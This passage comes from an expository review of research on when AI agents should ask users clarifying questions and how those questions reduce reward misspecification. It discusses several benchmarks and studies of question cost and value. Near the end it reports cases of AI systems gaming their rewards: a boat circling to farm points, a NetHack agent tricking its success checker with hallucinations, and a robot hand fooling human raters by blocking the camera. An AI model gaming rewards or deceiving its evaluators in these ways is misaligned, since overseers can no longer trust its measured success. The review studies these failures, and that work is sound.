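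When users could correct an answer to an ambiguous question, REVOIR often found no advantage in asking first. That makes sense for a chatbot, where a correction takes a single message. On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored around 6 percentage points higher than a version that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked for less clarification at higher reasoning effort. All the users were simulated, although REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator it was talking to.

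### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues published a simpler method in January 2026, without corrections. It shows what a system has to estimate before it can apply the rule:

1. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It considers a small set of closed questions, such as yes/no or multiple choice.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible intention would reply. Combined with the probabilities from step 1, this shows how likely each reply is.
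4. It adds each imagined reply to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The program calculates how much better the best action would then be, averages this over the replies and subtracts the cost of the question. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none has a positive one.

The model supplies the beliefs and the imagined replies, while the payoffs come from the task. In a game of Twenty Questions, naming the right animal out of 100 is worth 1 point, and in a medical version, picking the right diagnosis out of 15 is worth 10 points. In a flight task, the model sees five of the user's past choices and picks one of three new flights, which a hidden reward function scores. In a simulated online shop, the model receives a request with details removed, and GPT-4o scores the purchase between 0 and 1.

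Dong and colleagues compared their method with four others: acting immediately, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when necessary, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. They tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each task, while their own method needed no such tuning.

The flight task shows the benefit most clearly. With GPT-4 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the method earned an average reward of 0.36 with 1.5 questions, while the fixed strategy needed four questions to earn the same. The method also responds to stakes. In one diagnosis, the confidence rule reached 90% after nine questions and would have wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The new method asked thirteen questions and changed the diagnosis to constipation. In an animal game with the same cost per question, it stopped after eight questions with the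 right answer, alpaca, while the confidence rule asked seventeen.

The headline gain of up to 1.36 utility points in "high-cost settings" comes from the following comparison, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played both versions of Twenty Questions.

| Cost per question | Best rival | Value-of-information method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
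| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The 1.36-point gain came at the middle cost, and the method lost at the two highest costs. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that the score is the sum of ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20 points. For what looks like the same setting at a cost of 0.05, the appendix reports 4.05 for the method and 3.79 for the best rival, a lead of only 0.26.

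The last row is the most informative because the system did worse than one that never asks. A system with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects to gain, so on average this shouldn't happen. The result suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses. A model that overestimates how well it would understand the user after one more answer will ask too many questions, which does more harm when each question is a greater burden on the user.

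The experimenters chose the cost of a question themselves. They gave every question the same cost, however long or annoying it was, and varied that cost to see how the method responded. They call this a first approximation and leave measurements of real users to later work. Their description of the method as "parameter-free" is therefore only partly right. It has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to decide that a question costs a twentieth of what a correct animal is worth and, in the Ant example, what value to give a wrong pose.

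### Limiting interruptions

If nobody knows the exact cost of a question, a simple alternative is a limit. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave agents an interruption budget, a maximum number of optional questions per task. They also tried to measure how much each question takes out of the user:

attention cost A = sum over all questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

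Each surcharge runs from 0 to 1. Reading effort is high when a question is long, unclear or full of jargon. Avoidability is high when the user has already given the answer, the agent could look it up, the task doesn't need it or the user can't know it. A language model scores both. A question rated 16 out of 20 for readability and 8 out of 10 for value costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, while a hopeless one costs 3. The overall utility of a session is

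U = R − λA

where R is the task reward, from 0 to 1, and λ is the amount of reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost.

To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability alone matched their choices 73.6% of the time, nearly as often as the full measure, while question length did barely better than chance. People seem to mind avoidable questions much more than long ones. The annotators were reading transcripts, though, and had not been interrupted themselves.

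The main experiment tested eight models on four kinds of simulated customer service, with users who revealed their wishes only when asked. The next table compares each question budget with unlimited questions, where the average reward was 49.4 out of 100.

| Budget | Attention cost saved | Reward lost (points) | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
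| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues report that agents with a limit on questions keep 86% to 94% of the total reward, but much of that reward was available without asking anything. The last column is the fairer measure, and by that measure a limit of one question loses half the benefit of asking.

Questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention. A three-question limit therefore helps users who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention, and hurts those who would give up less. This break-even point is more useful than a single value for attention because users can decide which side of it they are on. As an illustration, if the λ of 0.03 set by Zhang and colleagues carried over to the Ant, the penalty for a question would be between 0.03 and 0.09, well below the expected penalty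 of 0.17 for a guess followed by correction.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly was alone enough to reduce the demand on users' attention by 16%. The benefit of asking also depended on the model, so a sensible budget for one model can be too tight or too loose for another. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained over 7 points of reward per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions for a gain of 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 for a gain of 31.9.

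A limit does not determine which questions to keep. When the agents checked each question against a record of what the user had already told them, attention cost fell by another 13% with little loss of reward. The same check without the record removed good and bad questions alike. Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptation of Dong's method, which scored 4.6 points lower at equal attention cost than an agent that had the same budget and chose its questions freely. But the adaptation valued a question by how much its answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not by how much it would improve the result, and its estimates did not correlate with the judged value of the questions it approved. Zhang and colleagues caution that this result applies to their version, not to the original.

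Missed requirements may be a bigger problem than too many questions. In the shopping tasks, each request left out about seven requirements, and agents with no question limit still uncovered only 31% of them. In a separate set of research tasks, where the user held up to 20 clues, question budgets saved less attention and did not improve utility at a λ of 0.03.

### Choosing which cases to clarify

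A limit can also apply across many requests. A team that generates 100 rewards might have time to answer questions about only 30 of them, so the system has to choose which. Zhang and Choi study this choice in *Clarify When Necessary* (2025). Asking helps only if the model would otherwise be wrong and would be right once it knew what the user meant. An ambiguous request with one dominant reading should therefore rank low, and so should a request that the model can't handle even after clarification.

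Intent-Sim has the model write a clarifying question and simulate ten answers to it. It groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated answers meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. When the task was to translate a sentence containing "trunk", 60% meant part of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. If the system could ask only one question, it would ask about the trunk because the entropy is higher.

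Clarifying a random 30% of cases captures 30% of the improvement from clarifying all of them. When Intent-Sim chose the 30%, it captured 49% with GPT-3 on ambiguous trivia questions. In the other five combinations of model and task, it captured between 15% and 37%, with three results below 30%. On a broader measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its best score was 0.63, though it was the best of the four methods in four of the six combinations. GPT-3 and Llama 2 are very old models, and current ones may rank cases better, but the results show that finding ambiguity is easier than finding the ambiguity that would cause a mistake. The study also used ready-made clarifying questions and correct answers, so the gains would be smaller in practice.

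### Importance and answerability

A system that decides to ask can burden the user less by asking fewer, better questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model named CLARITI to do this for bug reports with information removed. They first examined 700 incomplete reports to find which kinds of missing information do the most harm. Details of the error itself, such as the message or the place where the program crashed, had the strongest link with whether a coding agent fixed the bug, followed by instructions on how to implement the fix. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

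The researchers then looked at which questions a user could answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete bug report contained the answer. Users can see the information requested by "Which Python version?" and "Share the stack trace." But "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internals, which the user often hoped the agent would work out.

CLARITI's training reward is the average of four scores: whether the questions avoid repeating what the report already says, whether they are specific to the case, whether the user can answer them, and how important the information is. A set of questions that fails an early check scores zero on the later ones, which keeps the model from earning reward for questions that are easy to answer but useless. The evaluation used 250 incomplete reports and the same repair agent throughout.

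| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without importance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Complete report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed about as many bugs as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions; its lead of three reports out of 250 is too small to matter. It needed fewer questions mostly because it prioritized them better, as 26% of its questions concerned the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI wasted roughly two questions per report and GPT-5 three. The user was a program that copied its answers from the complete report, and a real person might know more or less than the report contains.

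For a reward, a question's importance would depend on how much the missing detail affects the trained behaviour, and a question would be answerable if it asked about something the user can observe. "Should the Ant end up on its belly or its back?" is both important and answerable. "What weight should orientation have?" concerns the same term in the reward, but hardly any user could answer it.

### How different users like to be asked

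Even a good question may annoy someone who didn't want one. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines 20 simulated user preferences about interaction, such as wanting no questions at all or accepting them only at the start. The training reward adds 0.05 if every question is easy to answer. It subtracts 0.1 for each question that makes the user think and then give up, and 0.5 for each that would require the user to read documentation or code. In the evaluation, a wrong solution to a vague request also counts as high effort if the agent asked no questions, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake.

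On a task of finding the right functions in a large program, the trained model respected the user's preference in 89% of the cases where it asked a question, up from 69% before training. When the training left out the reward for respecting preferences, the rate fell to 47%, even though the model learned to ask well on average.

The researchers also recruited 33 people with programming experience. The trained model asked questions in 98% of their sessions, and in 79% of cases they rated the number as about right. They more often complained that GPT-5 and the untrained model asked too few questions. But some found the trained model's questions excessive or generic. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other models, although its training had penalised them. The simulated users had evidently misjudged what real people find hard. A system that generates rewards could ask once how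 many questions the user is willing to answer, and when.

### Spreading the cost over many tasks

A question is more likely to be worth asking if its answer is useful more than once. Suppose a question about the Ant's pose has a cost of 0.40 to an impatient user, and the answer is worth 0.30 for one robot. The question isn't worth asking for that robot alone, but if the same preference will apply to a second robot, the answer is worth 0.60, which is more than the question's cost.

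*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, May 2026) presents CLIPR, a method that reuses answers in this way. CLIPR holds one conversation with the user, based on a few sample tasks, and turns it into a short list of rules. In one example, the user says that drinks should always be cold and that they don't want caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR writes "Always serve drinks cold" and a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. The agent consults these rules in every later decision. If its accuracy drops unusually far, it may ask a follow-up question, and it adopts a revised rule only if the revision does at least as well on past decisions.

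In a study with 30 participants, CLIPR asked up to five open questions and used the resulting rules to guide choices in 55 kitchen and related scenarios. If each question carried a penalty of 0.05, five questions would add up to 0.25, or less than 0.005 per decision. CLIPR made the choice the participant preferred in 84.0% of familiar scenarios, compared with 69.5% for GATE, which uses the raw conversation, and 61.4% for CIPHER, which learns from continual corrections. In unfamiliar scenarios, CLIPR's 87.3% was not significantly better than GATE's 85.3%. Participants rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating than both, and 96.7% agreed that the rules described them accurately.

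Hyk and Saisubramanian also report up to 96% fewer calls to the language model, but this figure doesn't count questions to the user. The method also needs the user to accept or reject every decision. The simulations supplied these responses automatically, so they don't capture the effort involved. The method assumes that preferences stay the same, and it can apply a rule too widely. For example, someone who wants the Ant on its belly may want a different robot on its back so that a technician can reach its battery.

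### One answer for a whole training run

The system uses a single reward many times, so one answer from the user affects the whole run. The answer about the Ant's pose determines the sign of the orientation term in every score the algorithm receives, and a rubric may be used to judge many thousands of responses.

Suppose a training run costs $2,000 and is wasted if the reward has the wrong sign. With the same 70% guess, a perfect answer is worth 0.30 × $2,000 = $600, and an answer that is wrong 10% of the time is worth $400. Hardly any question costs a user that much. If the run costs $1 instead, a perfect answer is worth 30 cents, and the system might as well guess and show the result. A system that applied the rule would therefore ask more before expensive runs. By contrast, the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly responded to the stakes.

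High stakes can also justify checking an answer. If the system asks about the pose twice and each reply has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it can follow the replies when they agree and default to the belly pose when they don't. It is then right with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7 ≈ 0.94, up from 0.90 with one reply. The second question is worth about $72 on the $2,000 run and about 4 cents on the $1 run. Repeating the same question would be worth less, because a user who misunderstood it once will probably misunderstand it again. It would be better to show the user two pictures of the Ant, one in each pose.

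## How much reward misspecification the questions prevent

An answer about the Ant's pose is worth $600 only if the right answer produces the right reward. A model may not ask, may ask about the wrong detail, or may write faulty code even after getting a good answer. Only experiments that compare results with and without questions can show how much of the potential benefit remains in practice.

### Measuring what a question prevents

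The most direct measure uses regret, calculated both times with the user's true reward:

regret prevented = regret without asking − regret after asking

For the Ant, a model that always writes R_belly has an average regret of 0.6, because 30% of users get the wrong pose and lose 2 of their 5 points. If the model asks first and 10% of the answers are wrong, the average regret is 0.2, so asking reduces regret by 0.4.

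Few studies measure how much reward misspecification the questions prevent. To do so, a researcher has to know the user's true reward and train an agent on every version of the generated reward, which can take hours each time. It's much easier to give an agent a task with a known right result and count how often it succeeds. Task success is itself a crude true reward, which gives 1 for passing every check and 0 for anything less, so a near miss scores the same as a disastrous failure.

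A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. If a model solves half of them after asking, its questions may have been poor, or the tasks may be too hard for it even with complete instructions. A third score, from runs with complete instructions, separates these explanations:

share of the gap closed = (score after asking − score without asking) / (score with full information − score without asking)

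In the Ant example, the average true reward is 4.4 without asking, 4.8 after asking and 5 with full information, so the question closes 0.4 / 0.6 = 67% of the gap. If the model's code also has a fault that makes the Ant twitch, every user loses the 1 point for stillness. The averages drop to 3.4, 3.8 and 4, and the question still closes 67% of the gap. But the best possible behaviour is still worth 5, so regret falls by only a quarter, from 1.6 to 1.2. The share of the gap closed measures how well asking makes up for missing information, and it leaves out any misspecification that has another cause.

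It also leaves out the burden of asking questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) account for this with a measure called normalised regret. They deduct points for every word the assistant uses and for useless questions, then see how much of the gap between an immediate answer and a reference strategy that asks well the assistant closes. Normalised regret is roughly 1 minus that share. On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both identified the user's meaning about 79% of the time. After deductions, though, GPT-4.1 closed about 42% of the gap and Llama 4 Scout only 3%, because it took nearly twice as many turns and incurred more penalties. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed 44%. When the task was to recommend a product, none of the three models tested did noticeably better than an immediate answer would have. These figures depend on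 how heavily the researchers penalised words and mistakes.

### Recovering information removed from long tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, published in February, report all three scores needed for the share of the gap. They took tasks from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues also used, and kept those that models could complete, or at least get halfway through, with full instructions. A language model then split each instruction into pieces of information. It rated how much damage the loss of each piece would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work it out (guessability), using only the values 0, 0.5 and 1:

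priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a file with any other name fails the task and the agent cannot find out the right one. The name of an equally critical input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder's contents. The method then deletes one or two pieces of the instruction. In one payroll task, the shortened instruction still named the attendance file, the salary file and the columns of the new spreadsheet, but omitted the request to calculate each employee's total earnings.

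Since these ratings are only a model's opinion, Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each shortened task several times and sorted the gaps by what happened:

- An outcome-critical gap made every attempt fail.
- A divergent gap led to different results, with at least one success.
- A benign gap did no harm, because the agents reliably worked out what was missing.

They discarded cases in which the deletion had created another valid task, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. Of 233 shortened tasks from TheAgentCompany, 146 had outcome-critical gaps, 54 had divergent gaps, 15 had benign gaps, and 18 were discarded as new tasks. A designer could sort the gaps in a reward the same way, by training with different values of an unstated weight and checking whether the behaviour changes.

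Five models attempted the final 285 tasks, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The next table shows the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models. It also shows the share of the gap, calculated from those averages.

| Benchmark | Complete instruction | Gap, no questions | Gap, questions allowed | Share of the gap closed |
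|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

On MCP-Atlas, questions closed about 60% of the gap for outcome-critical omissions and about 25% for divergent ones. For benign omissions, there was almost no gap. The averages therefore depend on the mix of omissions, which the researchers chose. Half of the MCP-Atlas tasks had outcome-critical omissions, and the proportion in ordinary reward instructions is unknown.

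The SWE-Bench Pro average combines models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 88% it achieved with complete instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the outcome-critical tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 72% when it had complete instructions. A model that asks can recover nearly all the performance it loses to incomplete instructions, and most of the shortfall on this benchmark occurs because the other models rarely or never asked.

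That doesn't explain the result on TheAgentCompany, where GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of its runs but gained only 6.5 percentage points. Poor questions may be part of the reason, since a judge model found badly targeted ones in 47% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions.

How the prompt described the user also made a large difference. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs and closed 59% of the gap, measured by partial credit. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and closed 38%. Asking about half as many questions lost about a third of the benefit, which some users would accept.

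### Gaps that don't stop the work

It also matters whether a detail is vague or missing, but studies disagree on which does more harm. When Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded 19% of the time when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file", and 30% of the time when the detail was deleted. They suggest that a vague phrase encourages the model to make a confident wrong assumption, while an obvious gap may prompt it to ask a question. *AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, found instead that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information.

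The study used 48 tasks, each written in seven versions. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of a file-counting task asked for a precise line count, while another version asked for a suitable summary and a third named the input file but did not mention any result. In each of 20,160 runs, a program checked whether the agent had completed the intended task and whether it had respected all the user's constraints, including any that the instruction omitted. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks.

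Agents could ask questions but received no answers. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. For example, if an agent asked about a missing goal, and the same model and harness succeeded in two of three runs with the complete instruction, the agent's run counted as 0.67 of a success.

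| What was unclear | Completed | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
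| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

When a constraint was missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every one. Nobody had told them the rule, and they had little reason to ask because the work went smoothly. Since no run succeeded, the 4% in the last row is roughly the share of runs in which an agent asked anything. A missing goal leaves the agent without a clear next step, and the estimated benefit of asking was much larger in that case.

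I think the last row of the table is the most worrying result for generated rewards. An agent can train without trouble on a reward that is missing a constraint, like the reward without a lava penalty, so the model that writes the reward gets no error message or failed attempt that would prompt a question.

The estimates are optimistic because they assume that every question gets a complete answer and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. They also depend on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses, so switching harnesses could raise the shares in the table even if the models stayed the same.

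### Facts that change the decision

Of these benchmarks, the one that comes closest to measuring regret is Ask2Decide, which Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, published in November. It consists of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, assigning nurses and blending ingredients for sweets. The agent has a short request and some records, but a few current facts are known only to an operator, who answers questions about specific items. Because these are optimisation problems, a solver can find the best plan, or at least a very good one, and score any other against it:

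loss = (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost) / lowest possible cost

The maximum loss is 1, which is also the loss for an infeasible plan. The loss is the same idea as regret, with the operator's real objective as the true reward.

The solver also calculates how much each hidden fact matters. It compares the problem with and without the fact and finds the plan whose worse loss across the two versions is smallest. That loss is the value of the fact. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The fact that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 has a value of 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records. The fact that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 has a value of 0, because the same plan is best either way. The benchmark pairs many decisive facts with similar ones that don't change the best plan, and an agent that understands the problem should ask about the decisive ones more often.

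In the task with the sweets, a change in the price of glucose syrup reduces the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so a question about it is worthless. A question about the price of maltose is useful because a change in that price does alter the recipe.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Knowing that each ride is limited to 25 minutes makes no difference by itself, but has a value of 0.141 once the agent knows all the other facts. The value of knowing Vehicle 1's return time falls from 0.353 to 0.007 under the same change. A system that judges one question at a time, as many of the methods in earlier sections do, could therefore skip a question that matters only in combination with another. The weights in a reward can interact in the same way.

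Four models attempted all 43 tasks. They could ask questions before their first plan and revise it up to twice if the operator rejected it. In a separate run, they received every fact at the start and submitted one plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Loss, first plan | Loss, after revisions | Loss, all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
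| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

When the models had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the loss came from facts they had failed to find out. The share of the gap that questions close can't be calculated, because the study has no condition in which the models couldn't ask. But GLM-5.3 Flash asked so few questions that its first plans give a rough idea of the result without them.

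The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the decisive facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes, so they only slightly favored the facts that mattered. This preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks: GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the look-alikes. Asking more questions would not by itself have solved the problem for these recent models.

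The models learned a good deal from having their plans rejected. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. This favours correcting a reward after seeing behaviour, at least where a second attempt is as easy as it was in this experiment. But on the 17 larger tasks, all four models still had an average loss of about 0.8 after their revisions.

### People and simulated users

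In most of these experiments, a language model answers as the user. In LHAW, for example, the simulated user had the original instruction in its prompt and supplied the deleted information whenever the agent asked about it.

People are less forthcoming than simulated users. For the Ask2Decide study, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, and compared their replies with those of an ordinary simulated operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies said only that the plan was wrong or gave a hint, without stating the fact that would have corrected it. The simulated operator left that fact out in 7% of its replies. An agent that receives the correction along with the rejection can repair its plan without asking a good question, so a test with a simulated user may overstate how well the agent would do with a real one.

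But the outcomes only partly fit this explanation. The same agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, worked with both kinds of operator:

| Operator | First plan impossible | Final plan impossible |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary simulated operator | 48.5% | 6.1% |

The final plans were slightly better with the simulated operator, as the explanation predicts. The first plans were better with people, so the simulation did not exaggerate the benefit of asking questions before making any plan, which corresponds to asking before writing a reward. With 79 sessions and 66 simulated runs, chance may account for some of the difference. The human operators also had the facts written out in front of them, and an optional tool showed them which fact a question was about. Someone with only a vague idea of how a robot should behave has no such list.

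The four-model results above came from a second simulated operator, which the researchers adjusted to match the human replies. It withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time.

Unlike many people, simulated users also normally know exactly what they want, read every question carefully and give the same answer twice. When Ta and colleagues removed some of these advantages, the benefit of asking shrank. Qwen 3.5 Flash kept about 25% of the possible benefit after costs with a cooperative simulated user, 4% with a vague one and none with one who contradicted themselves. Llama 4 Maverick's share fell less, from 26% with the cooperative user to 21% with the vague one and 15% with the contradictory one.

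*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) studied people who built spreadsheets with an AI agent, some of the time in a Plan Mode that asks questions and makes a plan before it edits. Participants directly answered 88 of its 99 questions. They expressed 44% of their requirements in those answers and only 14% after the agent had started editing. Of the new requirements, 37% came from questions and 10% from later corrections. The researchers conclude that planning first helped people build spreadsheets closer to their goals. The plan itself may explain some of this benefit, since participants saw it as well as the questions.

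### What remains when the intent is clear

Even after a perfect answer, the model still has to write the reward. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* shows how badly this can go when the user has stated a preference clearly. GPT-4o wrote rewards for agents that carry out long tasks as a series of subtasks, such as chopping an onion or fetching an egg. The usual "flat" reward code takes only the current situation and the agent's latest movement as input. The hierarchical form also takes the current and previous subtasks.

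In a simulated kitchen, the user wanted the agent to chop the salad ingredients in a fixed order, such as tomatoes, then onions, then lettuce. Among the rewards that still let the agent finish the salad, 93% of the hierarchical ones produced the right order every time, compared with 10% of the flat ones. A flat reward could in theory express the preference, but its code had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and GPT-4o usually wrote that code incorrectly. Human raters watched videos of the agents and scored how well they followed the preferred order on a scale from 1 to 5. The hierarchical rewards averaged 4.47 and the flat ones 1.70.

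In another simulated home, the agent had to keep away from a stool on its way to pick up or deliver an egg. The flat rewards applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down the egg, so it had no reason to avoid the stool on the way. On the researchers' measure of avoidance, where 0 is perfect, agents trained on these rewards averaged −35.2. Agents whose reward ignored the stool averaged −23.4, so the attempt to include the preference made the behaviour worse. If asked when to avoid the stool, the user would only have repeated the original instruction.

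A flat reward can't express some preferences. For example, if the agent should always fetch a different kind of item from the last one, the reward has to depend on what the last item was. Such preferences need a different form of reward, which users can hardly be expected to suggest.

An agent can also exploit flaws that nobody knew about. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found solutions their developers had not expected. The best known involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. A question about intent would probably not have changed the reward, because everyone involved already knew that the aim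 was to win and the researchers assumed that the score reflected winning.

In one case, researchers trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeons of the game NetHack, using a reward based partly on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods, but it never went looking for the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters appear to change into other characters. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success accepted it. The goal was clear, but the program checked for it incorrectly. The case also shows that task success can be a misleading measure, because anyone who read only the success rate would have thought the experiment had worked.

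Other agents exploited the simulator. In a game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to push ramps through the walls of the playing area so that the seekers couldn't use them. The reward for staying hidden was what the designers wanted, but the simulated physics allowed a move that would be impossible in the real world.

Asking the user to choose between clips of behaviour can create a false reward. In an early experiment with preference queries, people watched pairs of clips and picked the one in which a robot hand came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

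Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so the cases don't show how common such exploits are. They do show a limit to what questions can achieve, since a question could close the entire gap without preventing any of these failures. The agent would have behaved the same way with complete information.

### From task success to rewards

The results on task success apply only partly to generated rewards. Models that write rewards probably also fail to ask questions, or to ask about what matters, since these failures happen before the model uses the answer. The size of the benefit is harder to infer, because some differences between the two settings suggest it would be larger for rewards and others suggest it would be smaller.

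Asking about a reward weight can prevent less regret than asking for the name of an output file, because an agent without the file name fails, whereas a reward with a slightly wrong weight still trains an agent that does most of what the user wants. Training can even tolerate quite large errors, as it did in the simple games of Kwon and colleagues, where agents did much better than the labels they learned from. The user's answer may also be less useful. A file name fills the gap completely, but a verbal answer about a trade-off, such as the one between deliveries and collisions, doesn't specify the weight.

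On the other hand, training can magnify an omission that would rarely matter in a single task. The missing constraints in *AM-Bench* may be the best guide to how much misspecification the questions prevent, and the models almost never asked about those constraints.

A few experiments did measure the reward itself. MAPLE produced plans that scored better under the user's true weights, and Merker and colleagues recovered the true reward more accurately when their robot focused its questions on neglected features. *CRED* measured how closely the rewards it learned from people's choices correlated with the true one. In all three, the system learns the reward as a set of weights from choices, in some cases along with demonstrations or an instruction. None of them tests whether asking a question improves reward code or a rubric that a model writes from a sentence. *Masked IRL* doesn't test this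 either, because it clarifies the instruction without asking the user, and neither does PLGA, which asks the user but produces no reward.

No published trial seems to have generated rewards from the same underspecified instructions with and without asking the user first, trained agents on both, and compared their regret. Such a trial would also need rewards generated from complete instructions to calculate how much of the regret caused by underspecification the questions prevent. Merker and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a similar questioning step for their robot, which would name the features it is unsure about and ask whether they matter before requesting any demonstrations.
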